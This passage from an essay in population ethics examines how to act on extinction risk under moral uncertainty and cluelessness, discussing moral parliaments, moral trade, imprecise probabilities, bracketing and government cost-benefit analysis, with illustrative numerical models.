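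Gloor recommends some offsetting of this kind in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. If effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible, fund extinction prevention that may increase suffering, he thinks they should also fund targeted work on s-risks. He would fill most of their shared portfolio with projects that both sides value, such as careful AI policy, international cooperation and concern for nonhuman minds. But he would also allow a project that one view opposes if another view gains enough from it, and deciding how much is enough again requires comparing theories.

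Dividing money among views is not enough to make a portfolio acceptable under all of them. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, explains in *Worldview Diversification* that it splits its resources across several worldviews because it finds more than one plausible. If a funder split its money this way in the illustrative model with k = 10, and gave 40 per cent to work on the bad future, the portfolio as a whole would still be harmful under negative utilitarianism.

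The result also depends on whether the test applies to each donor's portfolio or to the whole community's. If it applies to the community's, a donor can fund extinction prevention alone as long as others do enough about the bad future, but might have to switch if they do too little. St Jules doubts that we have any fundamental reason to decide as a community, though cooperating may be useful. On some views, no offset is large enough to make a bundle acceptable. For example, if a moral rule forbids one of the projects, also funding a good one does not make the violation permissible.

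### A parliament of theories

The portfolio test gives a view held with 1 per cent confidence the same veto as one held with 60 per cent. A moral parliament instead gives each view influence in proportion to one's confidence in it. Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in the total view and 40 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism imagines 60 delegates for the first and 40 for the second. The delegates decide what the person should do by negotiating and voting.

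Newberry and Ord favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain, because any vote for an option it dislikes might decide the outcome. They suggest letting the delegates expect this lottery but actually choosing the option with the most votes, so that an option with hardly any support never wins. The deception would soon stop working in a real parliament, but it can continue here because the delegates are imaginary.

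In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40 per cent confident in a view that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The rest of her confidence is in views that oppose eating pork, one of which also opposes eating clams. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

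Averaging over theories can miss compromises. Suppose that option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. C never has the highest average, whatever the exchange rate between the theories' scores and however confidence is divided between them. A parliament might choose C, but only if the delegates dislike gambling. If each theory has the same number of delegates, those who care only about expected score would prefer an even lottery between A and B, which has an expected score of 5.5 on each theory.

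The delegates vote as individuals, so grouping or splitting similar theories makes no difference. If 60 delegates oppose survival, they have the same influence whether they all accept a critical level of 8 or half of them prefer 7.5. A theory on which everything matters a million times more also gets no extra delegates, so the parliament largely avoids fanaticism.

What the parliament decides about extinction still depends on its rules. In the earlier case, moving a point from the bad future costs ten times as much as moving one from extinction, so a budget that could move one point from extinction to survival could instead move 0.1 points from the bad future to the mixed one.

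| How the parliament of 60 and 40 decides (illustrative model) | Share spent on the bad future | Total | Negative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 0% | +70.6 | −18.5 |
| Each side spends its share | 40% | +51.7 | −5.7 |
| Both sides must agree, or nothing is spent | 95% | +26.0 | +11.7 |

The last row uses Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that chooses the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, compared with having no agreement. Here the calculation first raises each side's gain to the power of its share of the delegates, 0.6 or 0.4. If each side could otherwise spend its own share of the money, neither can gain from a deal in this example, so the result is the same as in the second row. If no agreement means no spending, the negative utilitarians have much more bargaining power, because they prefer no spending to spending on extinction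 prevention alone.

The result of a vote also depends on which options are included. Suppose the total view, negative utilitarianism and a critical-level view with c = 8 have equal numbers of delegates. In a majority vote, extinction beats survival by two to one. But a permanent small population on Earth, which has a total welfare of 94 in the model, would beat either of them by two to one, because the critical-level view ranks it first and the other two views rank it second. The total view only barely prefers it to extinction, but a simple majority vote ignores the strength of preferences.

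Voting can produce cycles too. If three equally credible theories rank three options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect, though they think a method that avoids fanaticism will almost inevitably have some problem like it.

Settling decisions separately can also waste opportunities for compromise. Suppose two equally credible views disagree about two decisions. One view has 10 units at stake in the first decision and 1 in the second, and the other has the reverse. If a separate lottery settles each decision, each view's expected gain is 5.5 of its own units. If the delegates negotiate over both decisions together, each can give way on the one that matters less to their view, and each view gains 10. Negotiating over every decision in a lifetime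 would avoid such losses, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord therefore recommend using common sense about how much to put on the agenda.

### Testing a parliament on existential-risk projects

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool that simulates a moral parliament. Users choose the worldviews, the number of delegates for each, and a method for dividing money among 19 hypothetical projects. One of these, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed.

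With the default settings and equal representation for every worldview, the Cassandra Fund does poorly under expected moral value, Nash bargaining and approval voting, in which delegates support every option they find acceptable. If users multiply its potential benefits by ten, expected moral value and Nash bargaining favour it, but approval voting still does not. Under presentism, the size of the future does not affect the project's score.

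Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, using a 2019 survey of its members' moral views. Utilitarians held two-thirds of the seats, and a quarter of them were negative utilitarians. The parliament chose among nine projects, three each on global health, animals and global catastrophes.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the worldview with the most delegates | Preventing global catastrophes |
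| Maximise expected moral value | AI and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Each worldview spends its share, with or without Nash bargaining | The widest mixture |

These results show how much the choice of method matters, but they are weak evidence about what to fund. Rethink Priorities invented the projects to bring out differences between worldviews, and its researchers found it hard to agree on the numbers. The tool also only partly represents disagreement about extinction. A worldview gives each kind of benefit an importance between 0 and 1, so it can treat creating future people as worthless but not as harmful. The tool does allow for projects that backfire, but this doesn't capture negative utilitarianism, on which a project can do harm by successfully preventing extinction. Rethink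 Priorities has since launched a fund that divides donations across causes, using a model that includes attitudes to risk and several ethical views.

### Trading with people who disagree

Real people with different moral views can bargain, just as the imagined delegates in one person's moral parliament can, even if each person is certain of being right. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and achieves much more of what they care about.

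Trade is possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they prefer to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

Supporters of the total view and negative utilitarians could do the same over a permanent ban on space settlement. If one donor was going to fund a campaign for the ban and the other an equally effective campaign against it, both could instead fund research that makes the bad future less likely. The trade can work even if each donor thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. If each was going to give $1,000, each would expect the two donations together to do as much for their own side as $500 given to their campaign alone. The trade would put $2,000 into research instead, so each gains if they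 think research is more than a quarter as valuable per dollar as their own campaign.

Trade can also change the policy itself. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most of their habitats. If winning is worth 100 to each side, losing is worth 0, and each has an even chance, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might value this outcome at 60. Both would then do better than the 50 they could expect from competing, because each gives up things that matter more to the other side.

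Tomasik has strong reservations about space settlement, but would let others pursue it in the hope that they will protect against future suffering in return. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that negative utilitarians have a 50 per cent chance of winning a contest over a ban that would cut the future population to 1 per cent of its size. The expected suffering would be 934 units. They would expect less suffering if they allowed settlement in return for safeguards that cut the chance of the bad future from 10 per cent to below 3.2 per cent. At 3.2 per cent, settlement is worth about 8,650 on the total view, compared with 3,565 for the contest. Supporters of the total view could therefore give up a lot to provide the safeguards and still do better than in the contest.

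| Chance that supporters of the ban would win | Highest chance of the bad future they should accept in a deal (illustrative model) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 80% | none |

If the ban's supporters had an 80 per cent chance of winning, even removing the bad future completely would not be enough, because the mixed future alone contains more suffering than they could expect from the contest.

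As the table shows, a weaker group has to accept a smaller share. Tomasik accepts that compromise depends on power, however unfair that seems, because a group that expects to win will not accept an equal share. In his example, deep ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and animal welfarists have 20 per cent. Without a deal, their expected payoffs are 80 and 20. Nash bargaining gives them about 88 and 34 under one plausible set of possible agreements, so both gain. A small group that expects to grow may prefer to wait for better terms.

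Moral trade can therefore help people find agreements that improve on what they expect to happen otherwise, but it doesn't settle whether preventing extinction is good. Future people and animals can't bargain for themselves, and a deal between supporters of the total view and presentists could be terrible according to negative utilitarianism. Ord recognises that a trade can make things worse according to people who take no part in it, but thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade.

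### Trust, threats and exaggeration

If Victoria and Paul trade, each has to trust that the other is keeping the agreement. Friends can ask each other, and strangers can exchange donation receipts or leave a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Trust is harder to establish when the promise is about how to govern distant planets.

It is harder still to know what would have happened without the trade. Paul might have become a vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria has gained nothing from the trade. Contracts can't solve this problem, because nobody can observe what Paul would otherwise have done, and he may not know himself. Ord thinks trades work best when they are short and the parties know each other well enough to believe what they say about their plans.

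People also have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. A negative utilitarian could threaten to campaign against pandemic prevention, or a supporter of the total view could announce a reckless plan to settle space, to get a better deal. Ord expects people to stop offering trades if the offers encourage too much bad behaviour. That would limit the damage but also prevent many good trades.

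These problems may help explain why moral trade is rare. In the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, and an appeals court later ruled this legal. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Republican donors with Democratic ones and send their money to charities instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

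Some people may not want to compromise. Offering money for something people hold sacred can make them less willing to give it up, though they may accept another sacred value in exchange. Someone who thinks that doubling the size of a happy brain makes it four times as valuable would rather have an even chance of getting all the matter in the universe than be guaranteed half of it. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

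Utilitarians have particular difficulty with promises. Ord points out that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage one's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that one should break it whenever that leads to a better outcome. People who expect to deal with each other again usually lose more by cheating than they gain. But a race to build the first superintelligent AI might happen only once, and the winner might never need anyone's cooperation again. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide up space is before anyone sends out the first probes. The groups could agree on a shared set of goals and build them into every probe, but this would work only if the AIs on board kept those goals for billions of years, and he doubts anyone could ensure that.

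## What should one do if the sign is unknown even on a single view?

Delegates in a moral parliament can bargain only if they know which option their own view favours. Someone certain of the total view could still have no idea whether preventing extinction is good, because they don't know how well the future will go. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no justified estimate of which option has better consequences. It differs from moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which view is right, so it would remain even if every dispute in population ethics were settled.

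The illustrative model has mostly used a 10 per cent chance that the bad future follows if humanity survives. Suppose instead that, given the evidence, every probability from 5 to 50 per cent is reasonable.

| View | Value of survival if the bad future's chance is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +8,230 | −2,300 |
| Critical-level, c = 8 | +230 | −10,300 |
| Negative utilitarian | −1,175 | −7,250 |

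On the total view, the sign is now indeterminate. Negative utilitarianism gives the same sign throughout the range, but only because the model leaves out wild animals and any other suffering that humans might relieve.

Everyday decisions, like decisions about extinction, can have unforeseeable effects. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of a cathedral music director in Passau who said that, when both were boys, he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as seeing a stranger drowning, one has no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future benefactor, so it seems fair to treat these possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cases, there are real reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

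### Imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule

One way to represent this kind of ignorance is to use a set of probabilities instead of one. The set contains every probability the evidence allows, such as all those from 5 to 50 per cent. Each option then has a range of expected values, and we need a rule for choosing between ranges.

Mogensen discusses the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every estimate in the set. An option is permissible unless another is better by this standard. On the total view, with the range above, the rule permits both promoting survival and not promoting it.

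As with the careers in law and music, this doesn't make the two options equally good. Counting the eight billion people alive today adds 40 units to the value of survival, but the range is then −2,260 to +8,270, and the sign is as unclear as before.

The rule can still exclude some options. Suppose a donor can move one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, move 0.1 points from the bad future to the mixed one, or do nothing. On the total view, leaving out people now alive, the first option is worth between −23 and +82.3, the second exactly +23.4, and the third 0. Doing nothing is impermissible because the second option is better on every estimate. The donor may choose either of the first two, provided they are sure that both projects will work as intended.

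Mogensen doubts that we are ever that sure. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation looks far better, but saving children also affects population size. The population might grow, or parents might respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of extinction, and on the total view a change of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point could matter more than the child's life. Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor who follows the maximality rule need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

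Aiming directly at the far future doesn't clearly help. Nobody can observe whether an attempt to reduce extinction risk has improved the next million years, and intuitive guesses about untested projects have a poor record when people can check them. Mogensen therefore doubts that the rule would require such work either.

Mogensen's argument works only if the set of estimates should be wide enough, and he admits that he relies on intuition for this and can't prove it. He also acknowledges problems with his decision rule, maximality. Suppose one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while another does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, but if the probability of the claim is imprecise enough, maximality permits someone to decline each bet in turn. A more cautious rule avoids this by judging every option by its worst estimate. But that rule is extremely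 pessimistic, and on the total view it would reject the extinction project above because its worst estimate is −23. Mogensen claims only that we can't rule maximality out. He is inclined to think that the usual priorities of effective altruists are right, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating our ignorance.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument he had developed the year before, which extends this doubt to every choice made for the impartial good. It has three premises:

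- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and no reason to think the two actions equally good either.
- Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions we can choose between.

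DiGiovanni calls the underlying problem unawareness. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone. We can name others, such as "misaligned AI takes over", but so vaguely that the description covers both wonderful and terrible futures.

The history of thinking about the far future gives DiGiovanni some support, because new considerations have repeatedly changed the apparent sign of an intervention. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might have wanted to build superintelligence quickly to prevent pandemics and wars. A supporter of AI alignment might have had doubts after learning about near misses. DiGiovanni expects that more such considerations remain undiscovered.

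Even a well-understood goal may be hard to promote. Research on controlling AI could make a takeover less likely, but it could also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites similar examples from Friederich: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens could help people make weapons, and warnings about catastrophe could give malicious people ideas. In the illustrative model, suppose a project might do anything from shifting 0.2 points from the mixed future to the bad one to shifting 1 point from the bad future to the mixed one. Its value on the total view ranges from −47 to +234. This kind of project seemed good on every view that counts future people, but its sign is now unclear on each of them.

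DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the effects we haven't thought of cancel out just because we don't know their direction, since not knowing the direction is different from having evidence that they balance exactly. Discovering one new danger would change what we expect of the remaining unknowns, and there is no reason to think that such updates would balance exactly.

Other critics say that informed hunches are at least slightly better than chance, as they are in forecasting elections and wars. DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence. But the hunches might reflect which possibilities people find interesting, and he sees no principled way to weigh them against this and other evidence. Some critics also point out that we have to choose something, but that doesn't give us an impartial reason for either option. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion,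 can still guide us.

### Replies from the 2026 competition

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of this argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays and that the judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*. The judges awarded prizes for the best essays, but not the additional prize of up to $50,000, because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

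The winning essay, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts imprecise probabilities for the sake of argument and tries to show that some preferences are justified anyway. Suppose there are two reasonable estimates. Option A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, option B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and option C is worth 4 on both. If these are the only options, the maximality rule permits C, although C is never the best. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both estimates, so it beats C. Under standard assumptions, if an option is not best on any estimate, some lottery beats it. If we can identify such options, we can reject them, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that no impartial preference is justified.

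Clifton, whose response Aldred and Tremlett include, likes the argument but doubts that people can tell which real actions are never best. A counterexample in the comments on *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* also undermined one of the essay's tests for identifying such actions. The remaining options may have little in their favour. For example, continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one estimate and terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause. Thornley's argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it may not help much with choosing a career.

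In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding objects to the maximality rule itself because a single outlying estimate can overturn a nearly unanimous verdict. In the illustrative model, survival is better than extinction on the total view if the chance of the bad future is between 5 and 40 per cent, but raising the upper limit to 41 per cent makes the comparison indeterminate. Vinding prefers degrees of justification. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the range from −2,300 to +8,230, the midpoint is 2,965 and the half-width is 5,265. Extinction is fixed at zero, so survival is better to a degree of about 0.56. A degree of 1 would mean that the whole range was at or above zero.

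Vinding's proposal uses information that maximality discards, but the result depends on where the range ends. If the upper limit were 60 per cent rather than 50, the degree would fall to 0.28, and above about 75 per cent it would become negative. Clifton considers the limits of real ranges "hopelessly fuzzy", so he doubts that the formula would often give an answer.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) attributes unawareness to limited time to work out the implications of what we already know, and claims that one can estimate how much unawareness remains after further thought. That seems reasonable for overlooked implications, but less so for facts that nobody has yet discovered.

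The third premise is the boldest because it covers every pair of available actions. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* proposes testing it by starting with a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, then gradually adding realistic complications. If pressing the button is clearly worse than not pressing it, the complications must at some point make the comparison arbitrary, and it isn't obvious that this happens before we reach any real choice. In an earlier answer to a similar objection, DiGiovanni puts the threshold where the verdict starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. This explains why we can choose a headache remedy without being clueless, but people may disagree about which ways of filling in the details are arbitrary.

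### Setting aside effects we can't judge

Most people would still choose the malaria nets, because the nets clearly save children and their other effects are speculative. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a rule called bracketing, under which one sets aside the beneficiaries for whom it is unclear which option is better and decides by the effects on everyone else.

Their example treats future people as a single beneficiary, whose welfare is −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. Suppose the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if the donor grants a child's wish, and anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent if the donor buys nets.

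| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +20 | −60 to +30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

Neither donation is better for everyone on all estimates. But if we set future people aside, the nets win by 10 to 1. (The published range starts at 30 per cent. On that range, the nets could never be better for future people than the wish, so there would be no reason to set future people aside.)

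Bracketing one person at a time can go wrong, though. Suppose we know nothing about the chance of rain, and must choose between these options:

| Option | Dina, Eli and Fay if it rains | Dina, Eli and Fay if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Whatever the weather, B gives a total of 20 and A only 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Eli, and likewise for Fay. If we set them both aside, only Dina is left, and A is better for her, so we would choose A. To avoid this, Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" version that looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear. The comparison is clear for all three people together, so this version favors B. If there are several such groups and the better option differs between them, it gives no verdict.

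In an essay that shared second place in the competition, Impartial Partially (a pseudonym) defends the "bottom-up" version, which considers each person separately. They argue that moral reasons come from individuals, and that only Dina has a definite complaint. Mogensen replies, in comments that Aldred and Tremlett quote, that this depends on how we identify people. If we call whoever would have 20 under B "Twiggy", then A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. DiGiovanni found the essay's argument fairly persuasive, but thinks it more plausible to consider moments of people's lives than whole people. He also doubts that any well-motivated version will tell us what to do.

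Both versions can rank three options in a cycle, because each comparison may set aside different people. Someone might then accept a series of exchanges that leaves them with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by ruling out plans that are worse overall on every estimate before applying bracketing to the rest.

### What bracketing implies for the far future

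We are usually more clueless about the distant future than about the next few years, so Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term work. They reject the reply that the permanence of events such as extinction makes some long-term effects predictable. Even if we knew which permanent states were better, we might not know which actions would make them more likely.

In the illustrative model, moving one point of probability from extinction to survival gives people now alive 0.4 units of welfare and changes future welfare by between −23 and +82.3. If we bracket the effect on future people, setting it aside because its sign is unknown, the total view favours preventing extinction because it saves people now alive, as presentism does. The total view would also have to judge a delay to AI mainly by its effect on people alive today, unless the effect on later generations were clear. Bracketing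 can therefore lead someone who cares equally about all generations to act as if only the present one mattered.

However, the result depends on how we group the effects. Kollin and colleagues suggest that grouping them by region of space and time may be more suitable than grouping them by person, partly because our choices change who will be born. Each future region might contain happy people or miserable ones, so our effect on it is unclear and we set it aside. We could instead group effects by the possible people who would live in each future.

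| Group | Effect of moving one point from extinction to survival (illustrative model) |
|---|---|
| People alive today | +0.4 |
| Possible people in the mixed future | +47 to +89.3 |
| Possible people in the bad future | −70 to −7 |
| Everyone together | −22.6 to +82.7 |

Now the effect on each group is clear, so the bottom-up version has nothing to set aside, and the total is as indeterminate as before. The top-down version doesn't help either. Preventing extinction has a positive combined effect on present people and those in the mixed future, but a negative combined effect on present people and those in the bad future. The table gives never existing a value of zero for the person, as the total view effectively does. Kollin and colleagues note that this assumption may make bracketing less useful for guiding action.

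Grouping by region therefore supports the near-term conclusion, while grouping by possible person supports none. But grouping by region is harder to justify, because welfare belongs to people rather than places.

### Setting aside moral theories

A newer proposal, metanormative bracketing, applies the same idea to moral theories. It responds to infectious incomparability, in which one theory's failure to rank two options means they can't be ranked by expected moral value either. For example, kicking a puppy might conceivably prevent extinction by outraging someone who then works harder on AI safety, so a consequentialist who is clueless about the far future can't say that kicking it is worse than leaving it alone. Metanormative bracketing sets consequentialism aside in this case and relies on the other theories, which imply that kicking the puppy is wrong.

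Setting aside views whose verdict is unclear can give surprising results about extinction. Suppose a person is 60 per cent confident in the total view and 40 per cent confident in negative utilitarianism. With the 5 to 50 per cent range for the bad future, moving a percentage point of probability from extinction to survival has an expected moral value between −42.8 and +44.7 in shared units. The total view's verdict is unclear, so the person sets it aside. That leaves only negative utilitarianism, which counts against preventing extinction. The same person would have supported the measure if they had been sure that the bad future's chance was 10 per cent. In practice, negative utilitarianism might also have no clear verdict, because of animals or a crueller civilisation rebuilt after a collapse. Still, the example shows that a view can gain influence just because its verdict is clear.

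On this approach, the case for near-term work is that far-future estimates rest on arbitrary guesses, which give only weak reasons to act however large the numbers are. Someone who considers those guesses reasonable could still let the far future dominate their decision. The verdict can also depend on how we divide up the theories, as it can when we act on our favourite theory. For example, an ethics that values both honesty and loyalty might count as one theory or two. One entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) objects that the method needs a rule for dividing theories, and that adding such a rule undermines the argument for near-term work.

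### Preventing catastrophe for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a case for reducing these risks that does not rely on the far future. They consider a set of American programmes against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that the programmes would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

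Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, since there will be fewer than nine billion people. For 330 million Americans, the reduction saves an expected 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or about 181,500 lives (after rounding). The Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, leaving $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the cost. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

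Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care about the far future should ask governments for this policy rather than one based on the value of future generations. A government that took the astronomical-value argument literally might cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges, and voters would soon remove it. It might also regulate technology so cautiously that people alive today missed out on cures. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids such sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

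Their argument works well for a government that answers to its living citizens. Presentists can accept it too, and so can supporters of the total view who bracket the far future. It doesn't show that survival is good on the total view all things considered, and it doesn't address negative utilitarians' concern about the suffering that a longer future might contain.

The case for the programmes also relies on the claim that they would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by saying that this is a low bar. If only living Americans count, the programmes break even at a reduction of about 0.08 points. If reasonable estimates ranged from a small increase in risk to a reduction of 0.5 points, the maximality rule would not require the spending, even on presentism. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects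 of the nuclear measures. The pandemic measures have firmer support, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.
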